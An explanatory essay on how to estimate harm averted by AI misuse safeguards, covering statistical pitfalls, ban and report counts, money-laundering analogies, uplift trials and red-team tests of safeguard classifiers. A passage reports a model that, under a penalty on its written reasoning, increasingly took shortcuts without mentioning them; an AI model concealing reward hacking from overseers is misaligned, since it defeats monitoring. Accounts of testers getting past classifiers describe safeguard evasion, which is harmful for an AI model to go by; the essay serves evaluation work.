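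If an estimate multiplies five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 3, and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel because some quantities will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is √5, or about 2.24, times as large as each individual error, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^2.24, or about 12. An estimate that a safeguard averts $10 million of harm would be compatible with anything from under $1 million to almost $120 million.

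Errors are often correlated. An analyst who overestimates attackers' abilities may also overestimate how many try, how many succeed and how much damage they do. If all five numbers were too high by a factor of 3, their product would be too high by a factor of 243.

Working on the most uncertain number first is usually best. If the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 30 and the other four numbers by a factor of 3 each, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 57. Knowing the other four exactly would only reduce that to 30.

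### What is known about attempts to misuse AI

One possible source for this estimate is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that had collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by October 2025, 279 of them since the start of that year. Hoffmann, who used it to study how AI causes harm, warns that its mix of incidents doesn't necessarily reflect what happens in the world. The database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. One entry may cover a single event or a whole series that the press reported as one story. The database also leaves out gradual harms, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI.

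These gaps matter even more for an estimate of attempts. Journalists can report on a deepfake that went viral, but they rarely hear about requests for deepfakes that a model refused. Victims of a scam may not know the scammer used AI, and outsiders usually can't tell which model was involved. A rise in entries could mean more misuse, more use of AI in general, or more reporters covering the subject.

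Developers can detect some attempts that never become news, but only on their own services. A person who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer. Walker and Unger point out the same difficulty with a Dutch study of 52 criminal cases, where nobody knew whether the launderers in those cases made up 0.5% or 50% of all launderers in the Netherlands. If each case involved one launderer, the total could have been about 10,000 or about 100. The police may also have caught mainly the careless launderers.

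Analysts can also ask experts, who may know about cases that never became public. But experts' jobs can bias them in either direction. Walker and Unger note that officials who fight money laundering every day may overestimate it, or may underestimate it because they believe they are doing their job well. In Walker's early Australian work, estimates of the share of drug money that criminals launder ranged from 20% to 90%. For AI, analysts can reduce these problems by asking about narrow quantities that the experts have observed, such as the share of banned users who return within a month. Analysts can also collect answers before the experts confer, and include some questions with known answers to check whose judgement is reliable. These steps don't help if the experts lack relevant experience.

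Surveys of victims avoid some of these difficulties but have others, as estimates of the cost of cybercrime show. In 2018, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the security company McAfee put the worldwide cost at nearly $600 billion a year. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, forecast $6 trillion for 2021. Cybercrime is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in three years. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the larger figure includes lost productivity and damage to reputation, among other things.

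Extrapolating from a survey can create huge errors even when everyone agrees on a definition. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley pointed out that a few large losses can dominate the results. If one person out of 1,000 reports losing $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average loss and, in a population of 200 million, $10 billion to the national total. If the person exaggerated or typed an extra zero, most of the $10 billion is imaginary, and no opposite error can cancel it because nobody reports a negative loss.

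### Estimating the undetected from two detectors

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. Later they catch another batch and estimate the total from the share that is marked. A developer can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many abusive accounts it has missed, provided that it has two separate ways of finding such accounts.

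Suppose one detector flags 200 accounts, another flags 150, and 30 accounts are on both lists (invented numbers). The second detector found 30 of the first detector's 200 accounts, or 15%. If it finds 15% of all abusive accounts, its 150 flags imply a total of 1,000:

total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two detectors together found 320 different accounts, which leaves about 680 of the estimated 1,000 undetected. Because both detectors found only 30 of the same accounts, the estimate is uncertain. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be between roughly 700 and 1,300.

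The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an account no more likely to be on the other. Detectors that share signals violate this assumption. If both flag words such as "explosive", both will find the users who write openly and miss those who use code words. The overlap will then be too large and the estimated total too low. For example, with an overlap of 60 instead of 30, the formula gives 500.

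Even detectors that use different signals may find the same people, because some users are easier to catch. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 abusive users are careless and 500 are careful. The first detector catches 36% of the careless users and 4% of the careful ones, for a total of 200. The second catches 27% and 3%, for a total of 150. The expected overlap is about 49 users, nearly all of them careless, so the formula gives an estimate of about 610 abusive users instead of 1,000. If the detectors never caught careful users, the estimate would leave out that whole group.

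Other mistakes make the total too high. If the developer bans accounts as soon as one detector flags them, the other detector may never see them, and the overlap shrinks. The developer should therefore run both detectors on the same past records. Innocent accounts also inflate the total, since two detectors seldom flag the same innocent account. Suppose that 50 of the accounts on each list are innocent and none is on both lists. Removing them changes the calculation to 150 × 100 ÷ 30, which gives 500 abusive accounts instead of 1,000. Someone therefore has to review a sample of the flags before using the formula.

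The result is a count of accounts, and one person may have opened 20 of them. It covers only people who got as far as using one service during one period.

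## Reading counts of bans, blocks and reports

AI developers regularly publish how many accounts they ban and how many cases they report to the authorities. People use these numbers as proxies for the harm averted, which nobody can count. A proxy can grow without a matching growth in harm averted, a problem called proxy inflation.

Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts in one month and 20,000 in the next. Twice as many people may have tried to misuse the system, perhaps because the number of users doubled while the share who misuse it stayed the same. Or the developer may have installed a better classifier, or prohibited something it used to allow. Only the better classifier would mean that detection had improved.

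The developer can partly separate these explanations by running the new classifier on the first month's records, under the same rules. If it flags 18,000 accounts in that month, misuse grew by only about 11%, and most of the rise in bans came from better detection. Outsiders don't have the records, so they can't check this unless the developer publishes the result.

### Suspicious activity reports in the United States

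US firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, 280,000 in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022, according to Judge and Kashyap. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million for that fiscal year, while Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also uses FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. The 4.8 million figure shouldn't be added to Judge and Kashyap's series, because FinCEN's review gives 4.3 million for fiscal 2022, compared with their 3.6 million for 2022.

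The number of reports grew partly because Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to report beyond banks to businesses such as casinos and money transfer firms. But banks also file far more than they used to. Judge and Kashyap say the data can't show whether this reflects more fraud, better detection technology or banks protecting themselves with low-quality reports.

A reporting rule with a fixed dollar threshold also covers more transactions over time, because inflation pushes more ordinary ones above it. Banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and cash transactions above $10,000 even if nothing looks suspicious. FinCEN calculated that doubling both thresholds would, with the same amount of crime, have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018.

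Counts can also rise and fall with the activity they are supposed to control. Orrick (2026) describes a 62% fall in reports of suspected human smuggling in 2025, from 29,266 to 11,018. FinCEN noted that illegal crossings of the US border with Mexico fell significantly at the same time. If the number of reports were the measure of success, the system would appear to have got much worse.

### How too many reports can hide the useful ones

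A rising count can even mean that investigators learn less. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of how this happens.

In the model, a bank monitors transactions and gets an imperfect signal about whether each one is laundering. It decides whether to report the transaction, but it can't convey how suspicious the transaction is. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

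Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is suspicious for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and for 90 of the 900 honest ones. If the bank reports these 180 transactions, half of its reports are correct. Only ten of the 820 unreported transactions, or 1.2%, are laundering.

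The government's best strategy is to investigate each transaction in proportion to how likely it is to be laundering. If it has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transaction and a 1.2% chance for an unreported one, it catches about 45 of the 100 cases of laundering.

A transaction that looks innocent still has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and if it is, there is a 1.2% chance that the government would find out. Not reporting it therefore costs the bank an average of about 0.015% of the fine. If filing a report costs $50, not reporting is cheaper as long as the fine is below about $336,000. With a higher fine, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions.

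The number of reports then rises from 180 to 1,000, but they carry no information, because every reported transaction has the same 10% chance of being laundering. The government investigates each one with a 10% chance of success and catches ten cases instead of 45. Even if it spent as much as before, it would catch only about 21. (In the model, the cost of investigating a transaction rises with the square of the chance of success.)

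A fine can also be too low, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring at all. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, the fine must be at least about $17,000 in this example. Fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates unreported transactions harder and the bank is more likely to be fined for not reporting. If the harm rose by half, the highest fine that still produced useful reports would fall from $336,000 to about $224,000. Takáts recommends lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for each report.

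The US record fits the model but is a weak test of it. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and reports multiplied, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts has to assume, from rough estimates, that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that the authorities inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, but the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. So pressure doesn't always overwhelm investigators with useless reports, though a study of inspections can't show what much larger fines would do.

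### How countries are graded on effectiveness

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tries to look beyond the number of reports. Since 2013 it has judged countries on 11 "immediate outcomes" as well as on their laws, grading each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. The outcomes include whether banks apply the rules and report suspicious transactions, whether the authorities prosecute launderers, and whether they confiscate criminals' money.

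Pol, whose estimate of the interception rate is among the lowest, argues that most of these are activities relabelled as outcomes. The criticism is largely right, since none of the 11 outcomes is a reduction in crime. Prosecution and confiscation are closer to the purpose of the rules than filing a report is, but a country can prosecute and confiscate more while crime stays the same or grows.

In its 2016 review of the United States, the FATF praised the capability of law enforcement, partly on the basis of statistics such as the number of money laundering charges. Judge and Kashyap object that a high number could instead reflect a tendency to criminalise too much, since prosecutors have often added laundering charges to minor drug offences. They also note that countries' representatives at the FATF often work within the system under review.

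The current round of assessments, which began in 2024, puts more weight on effectiveness and on each country's main risks. It assesses banks and other financial firms separately from businesses such as law firms and estate agents, and gives countries deadlines for fixing the most important weaknesses. This should make the grades a better measure of how well a country applies the rules. But there are still 11 outcomes, and a change in the amount of crime still isn't one of them.

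### Use of a report is not proof of its effect

Supporters of the reporting system often point out that investigators use the reports. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Those reports include cash reports as well as suspicious activity reports.

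The survey also asked staff who had used the reports to start or assist new investigations whether they could generally have got the same information another way, a question closer to the counterfactual.

| Could they have got the information elsewhere? | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Yes, about as efficiently | 7% |
| Yes, but less efficiently | 33% |
| No | 47% |
| Don't know | 13% |

This is much better evidence than the 72%. It suggests that the reports often give investigators information they would otherwise lack. It doesn't establish how many cases would have failed without the reports, because an investigator who lacks one piece of information may still solve the case with another. Judge and Kashyap go further than such evidence allows when they write that there is "no doubt" that the system makes a difference in deterring crime. The survey was about investigations, which wouldn't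 include people whom the rules deterred from committing crimes.

Figures from the tax authority's criminal investigators show how much the choice of statistic matters. In fiscal 2025 they searched the data in 94% of their cases, and in 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main suspect had at least one filing, according to FinCEN. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. The 88.6% is weaker evidence of the reports' value than it looks, because firms filed 21.5 million cash reports that year, and an honest shopkeeper who banks a lot of cash can have one. The 11.7% doesn't measure the reports' effect either, because some of those investigations would have started anyway, and reports may have been decisive in others that began with a different lead.

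Better figures would require agencies to record what each report contributed. In 2021, Congress directed the Department of Justice to publish statistics such as how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had supplied these statistics, and that most didn't collect the data. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) had already described the reports' potential value to investigators as unknown.

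### What AI developers publish

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 misuse report aren't typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers can learn from them what attackers do, but not how common misuse is or whether it is growing. Anthropic tries to judge uplift in each cyberattack by its speed, scale and depth. For example, criminals who broke into a software company took only hours to go from first access to stealing data in bulk. In another case, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

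Measuring uplift would require comparing these times with those of a similar group working without AI, which the report doesn't give. An analyst could look for a comparison in the same group's earlier attacks. To estimate the harm averted, the analyst would also need to know what the group did after the ban. The ban came too late for many victims. Before Anthropic stopped one operation, which it links to Russian espionage, the attackers had copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Banning the attackers may prevent further thefts, but a count of bans also includes cases like this one, where the safeguards failed to prevent a theft.

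Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The low count might mean that the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos work, that fewer people had access to these models, or that their users hid misuse better.

Anthropic staff also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts, which the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misuse related to cyberattacks (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, and point out that users increasingly asked for help with steps that attackers take after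 breaking into a network.

They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the change. It could even explain all of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 500 serious and 1,000 minor offenders in each half of the year, and that the developer catches 10% of each group in the first half. It bans 50 serious and 100 minor offenders, so 33% of the banned accounts belong to serious offenders. In the second half it catches 25% of the serious offenders and still 10% of the minor ones. Now 125 of the 225 banned accounts, or 56%, belong to serious offenders, although the number of offenders in each group hasn't changed.

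The 832 accounts also include only those with enough detail to analyse. To measure a trend in misuse, Anthropic would have to apply the same detection method to random samples of accounts from both periods. To estimate harm averted, it would also need to know how many of the planned attacks would have succeeded, and how many went ahead with other tools.

The largest number, the count of banned accounts, is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It doesn't break the figure down by reason, and Anthropic's policies include rules about which countries people may use Claude from. The total could therefore include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as bans for writing ransomware. It could also include many accounts that one person opened automatically.

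Anthropic also reports 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded, or about 11% of appeals and under 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage shows how often bans are mistaken, because users did not appeal about 97% of bans. Some of the users who didn't appeal had broken the rules, while others may have been innocent and opened an account elsewhere. An outside reviewer could estimate the rate of mistaken bans by checking a random sample. If bans were also broken down by reason, an analyst could at least exclude those that have little to do with harm.

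Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, 12,614 of them because an image matched one that was already known. Such a report may help catch an offender, but it isn't evidence that Claude would otherwise have helped anyone produce new material.

Other developers also publish mainly case studies. OpenAI's check on how many people saw the campaign against Sanae Takaichi is more informative than a count of bans. To estimate harm averted, OpenAI would also need to measure how well a campaign would have done with ChatGPT's help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini. If several developers shared such data, they could see how often a group banned by one turns up at another, and subtract those cases from their estimates of harm averted.

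### When dangerous users are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the people it looks for are rare enough. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a developer's 10 million users are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 dangerous users and about 10,000 who are not dangerous.

| | Users | Flagged |
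|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Not dangerous | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged users is dangerous. Detecting every dangerous user would barely raise that share, since it would add only five people to the list. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to almost 9%. Human reviewers could raise it further. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous users on the original list and wrongly confirm 1% of the others, they would confirm about 86 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones.

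The total number of flags is almost useless as a measure of the danger. If the number of dangerous users doubled to 200, the total would rise by less than 1%. If the rate of false alarms rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, the total would rise by about 20%. A developer that published the total would report a surge when only false alarms had increased, and would miss a doubling of dangerous users.

### Pressure on what gets reported

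Like the banks in Takáts's model, AI developers can have reasons to report too much. In 2025, the US clearing house received more than a million reports of child sexual abuse material connected to AI, up from 67,000 the year before. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it had gathered for training AI models. The increase therefore does not show that many more people were using AI to produce such images. Removing the material from the training data was worthwhile, but the clearing house said the reports lacked the details needed to act on them.

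A tragedy can also create pressure to report. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June because of violent content, but had judged that the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. Canadian politicians demanded an explanation and wanted AI companies to refer more such cases. Any statistics would have counted the ban as a success, but it didn't prevent the attack, and a referral to the police might have.

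A lower threshold would have drawbacks, however. If the developer in the invented example referred every flagged user, the police would receive about 106 names for each dangerous person. They might investigate each name less thoroughly, as in Takáts's model, and they would visit some harmless people. The sensible threshold depends on how well human reviewers can narrow the list first and on what the police can do with the names.

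Penalties can also make a count fall without reducing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an example. While training a model, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% fall therefore doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts, and a larger share of them had become hard to detect. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

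### Better things to count

A developer can estimate how common misuse is by having people review a random sample of all conversations, including those that no detector flagged. In an invented example, reviewers find 20 harmful conversations in a sample of 10,000. That is 0.2%, or 20,000 if there were 10 million conversations in total. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 12,000 and 31,000. Unlike a count of bans, this estimate doesn't rise just because a detector improves, as long as reviewers use the same definition of harm.

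Random samples work poorly for the rarest dangers. If 100 out of 10 million users are dangerous, a sample of 10,000 users will usually contain none of them. Finding none would only show that there are probably fewer than 3,000 dangerous users among the 10 million. The developer can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily among users who look risky and correcting for that, though it will still miss people who look harmless.

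Combining the prevalence of misuse with the number of correct bans gives the miss rate, the share of abusive accounts that the safeguards fail to catch.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts (estimated from a random sample) | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| Abusive accounts banned | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Abusive accounts missed | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 50% |

A developer that published only its bans could report an increase of a third, even though the number of abusive accounts still active has grown twelvefold.

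Counts also need to be weighted by severity. In the US data on human smuggling, banks filed only about 3% of the reports from 2023 to 2025 but accounted for about 61% of the money, an average of around $1.5 million per report, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*. Money transfer firms and similar businesses filed about 97% of the reports, at an average of roughly $8,000. A count of reports alone would make the banks look unimportant. The amounts are also only a rough guide to severity, because the activity is only suspected and a small payment can be part of a serious crime.

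For AI misuse, the natural weight is the expected harm if the developer did nothing. If a typical spammer would cause $20 of damage and a typical ransomware gang $500,000, banning one more gang matters as much as banning 25,000 more spammers. Expected harm has to include the chance of success. Guru and colleagues' risk score deliberately adds up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact instead, so a user can score highly on two of these even if an attack has no chance of working. That is reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but adding up the scores of banned users would not give the harm that the bans averted.

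## Testing what a safeguard does under controlled conditions

Counts of bans and blocks have no comparison group, but researchers can create one in an experiment. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign volunteers to do a task with an AI model or with only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. In a safeguard test, they hire people to seek harmful help from a model and record how much time or effort it takes. Estimating the harm averted requires knowing both how much the model's help adds and how hard the safeguard makes it to get.

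### What AI added in four trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no instructions beyond the goal of each task. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

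Three other trials tested knowledge and planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which 527 people wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded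 the plans without knowing which ones came from people with AI.

| Trial | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core steps, against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Anthropic | Planning | Scores 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4; 1.7 times with Claude Sonnet 4, not statistically significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
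| Gupta and colleagues | Planning | Uplift above a preset standard for radiological weapons only |

The ratios for Anthropic's trial come from a list that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled. The brackets show 95% intervals, which are roughly the range of true values that fit the data. For the laboratory trial, AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

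The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The trial was only partly randomized, because ten of the novices alternated between working with and without AI.

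AI seems to have helped much less in the laboratory than on a computer, although the trials differed in other ways too. Before Active Site's trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Yet in the trial, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. AI did help people get further. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance.

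### Designing a trial that could detect a danger

Active Site's main result doesn't rule out that AI made a difference. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

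Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also warn against strict corrections for multiple comparisons, which can hide real risks. Amazon's rule included a strict correction of this kind. It counted uplift only if AI improved both plans written from scratch and revisions of existing plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after the correction and at least a tenth of the scale. In the chemical trial, AI improved some revisions, but this didn't meet the rule.

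Claiming that a model is safe requires a different test. Researchers should decide beforehand the largest increase that would be too small to matter, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's result would pass if the limit were a fivefold increase, because its interval ends at 2.62, but it would fail if the limit were a doubling, even though the AI group did slightly worse.

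Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI model on its own. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that the models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Someone with more practice might gain more than the trial suggests. When researchers use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend first checking that success at such a task predicts success at similar tasks. Otherwise, the trial may measure an ability that has little to do with the danger.

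### Why few trials compare a model with and without its safeguards

Developers mostly run uplift trials to decide whether a model needs safeguards, so they want to know the most it could help an attacker. Refusals would reduce the help they measure, which is the reason Anthropic gives for removing the safeguards in its planning trial. The uplift found in a trial without safeguards is the most that safeguards could prevent for the people and task it covers.

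Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. That is a reason for concern, but no group in the trial used models without safeguards, so the trial can't show how much the safeguards reduced the novices' success. Some of the questions also came from a benchmark of ordinary research tasks, which safeguards shouldn't block.

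Measuring the safeguards' effect directly would take three groups. In an invented example, 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an unprotected model and 15% with a protected one, so the safeguards remove 15 of the 20 percentage points that the model adds. For a 95% chance of detecting the gap between 30% and 10%, a trial needs about 100 people in each group, but the smaller gap between 30% and 15% takes about 200. Three groups of 200 would be about four times as many people as Active Site recruited.

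Amazon came close to such a comparison. After finding uplift for radiological weapons, it retrained the model, updated its content filter and repeated the test. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no figures, so the reduction could be anything from a slight drop to the removal of all uplift.

Tests without human participants are cheaper, and they can show which part of a system changed an answer. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) gave Claude Opus matched biology questions, some harmless and some open to misuse, and passed its answers through additional filters. Claude itself refused the riskier questions 55.3 percentage points more often. One filter reduced that gap by 4.3 points and another left it unchanged. Anyone looking only at the final refusals might have credited the filters for a gap that Claude's existing safeguards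 had produced. Mahato doesn't claim that the safeguards reduced biological risk, because the study didn't measure what people could do with the answers or what harm followed.

### How much effort a safeguard demands

In safeguard tests, people try to defeat the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published principles for these tests in 2025, and Clymer and colleagues follow its five steps in their example. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and in what scenario. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence on how well they work, and plans how to keep assessing them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are or are not good enough. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* stresses that developers need thresholds so that a result leads to a decision about release.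 Without a threshold, a developer could call a test a success whether the safeguards resisted attack for ten hours or 100.

In the version by Clymer and colleagues, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Testers try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the model has fulfilled after a given number of hours. A risk model then converts the hours into a probability of harm.

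Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when they have triggered a ban, lets them continue, and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account for each ban. For example, suppose a tester works for 30 hours and triggers four bans, and another team finds that getting a new account takes five hours. The total is then 50 hours.

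Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 testers who got past the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four took an average of 50 hours, and at least 33 hours each.

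That average leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose 100 testers work for up to 40 hours each and four succeed, after 30 hours on average (again invented). The group spends 3,960 hours in total, or 990 hours per success. Using 30 hours as the typical time needed to get past the safeguard would make it look far weaker than it is for most testers, while using 990 would hide that a few people can do it within a week.

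On seven of the eight questions, the successful testers' answers also contained fewer of the important details than the unprotected model's answers. Part of this gap arose because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the gap overstates how much detail a determined attacker would lose. The result also may not apply to the classifiers that Anthropic released, which were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warns that these might be easier to get past.

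### Why the results may not carry over

Because volunteers differ from offenders, a study can underestimate or overestimate what offenders could do. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates on hourly pay, who worked four hours a day and couldn't ask anyone for help. An offender might work longer, be more motivated and have skilled help. But Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an offender would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. In a safeguard test, the testers may be more skilled than most offenders, but they don't risk a police investigation.

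The tasks also cover only part of a plot. Nobody carried out the plans in the Anthropic and Amazon trials, so the scores depend on experts' judgement of what would work. Active Site tested real laboratory skills, but as separate tasks, which are easier to complete than a project that combines them. An analyst therefore shouldn't multiply the risk of an attack by the ratio from a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future repeat of Active Site's trial that found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it shows that they expected other obstacles to limit much of the effect.

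Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Two new models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Vaccaro and colleagues list trials where people tried to work out how to reconstruct a virus. The ratio was 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, both of which Anthropic released in 2025. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a full trial only when the prediction is worrying. That would save time, but the gap between o3's benchmark scores and Active Site's results suggests that these predictions could be badly wrong for laboratory work.

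Uplift can also shrink when other tools catch up. A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 rates ways of getting past its cybersecurity safeguards and measures the attacker's gain against the tools available at the time. One example is a famous software flaw that became public in December 2021. Help finding it would have been a serious matter then but scores zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

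The hours testers need to get past a safeguard measure how hard it is to find a method, but most attackers may not have to find one themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try and ten succeed after 50 hours of work each. The safeguard stops the other 990 as long as the ten keep the method to themselves, but if one of them posts it online, the safeguard could stop almost nobody until the developer fixes the problem. Anthropic's draft scale therefore includes how easily an attacker could obtain a method. The speed of the fix also matters, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. A test that lasts a few weeks and produces a number of hours does not measure how methods spread or how quickly the developer blocks them.

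### Pessimistic tests and their cost

A developer can answer many of these objections by testing the safeguard under harsher conditions than it would face in actual use. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent than the novices they represent, with good resources and a strong incentive to succeed. If these testers rarely get past the safeguard, novices working alone probably won't. This argument works well for deciding whether to release a model, where the developer needs to know that the remaining risk is below some limit but doesn't need to know exactly how large it is.

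Pessimism about attackers works less well for estimating harm averted, because that harm is a difference between two risks. Suppose that 20% of real attackers would succeed without the safeguard and 10% succeed with it, so it prevents ten successes per 100 attempts (all numbers here are invented). Very skilled testers might succeed 18% of the time with the safeguard in place, which would lower the estimate to two. That is too low, but it errs on the side of caution. If the analyst also uses skilled participants to measure success without the safeguard, and 40% of them succeed, the estimate rises to 22, which overstates the safeguard's benefit by more than a factor of two.

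When an analyst multiplies several pessimistic estimates together, their errors also compound because they are all in the same direction. A developer that acts on the result may tighten its filters and turn away many more honest users for little gain in safety.

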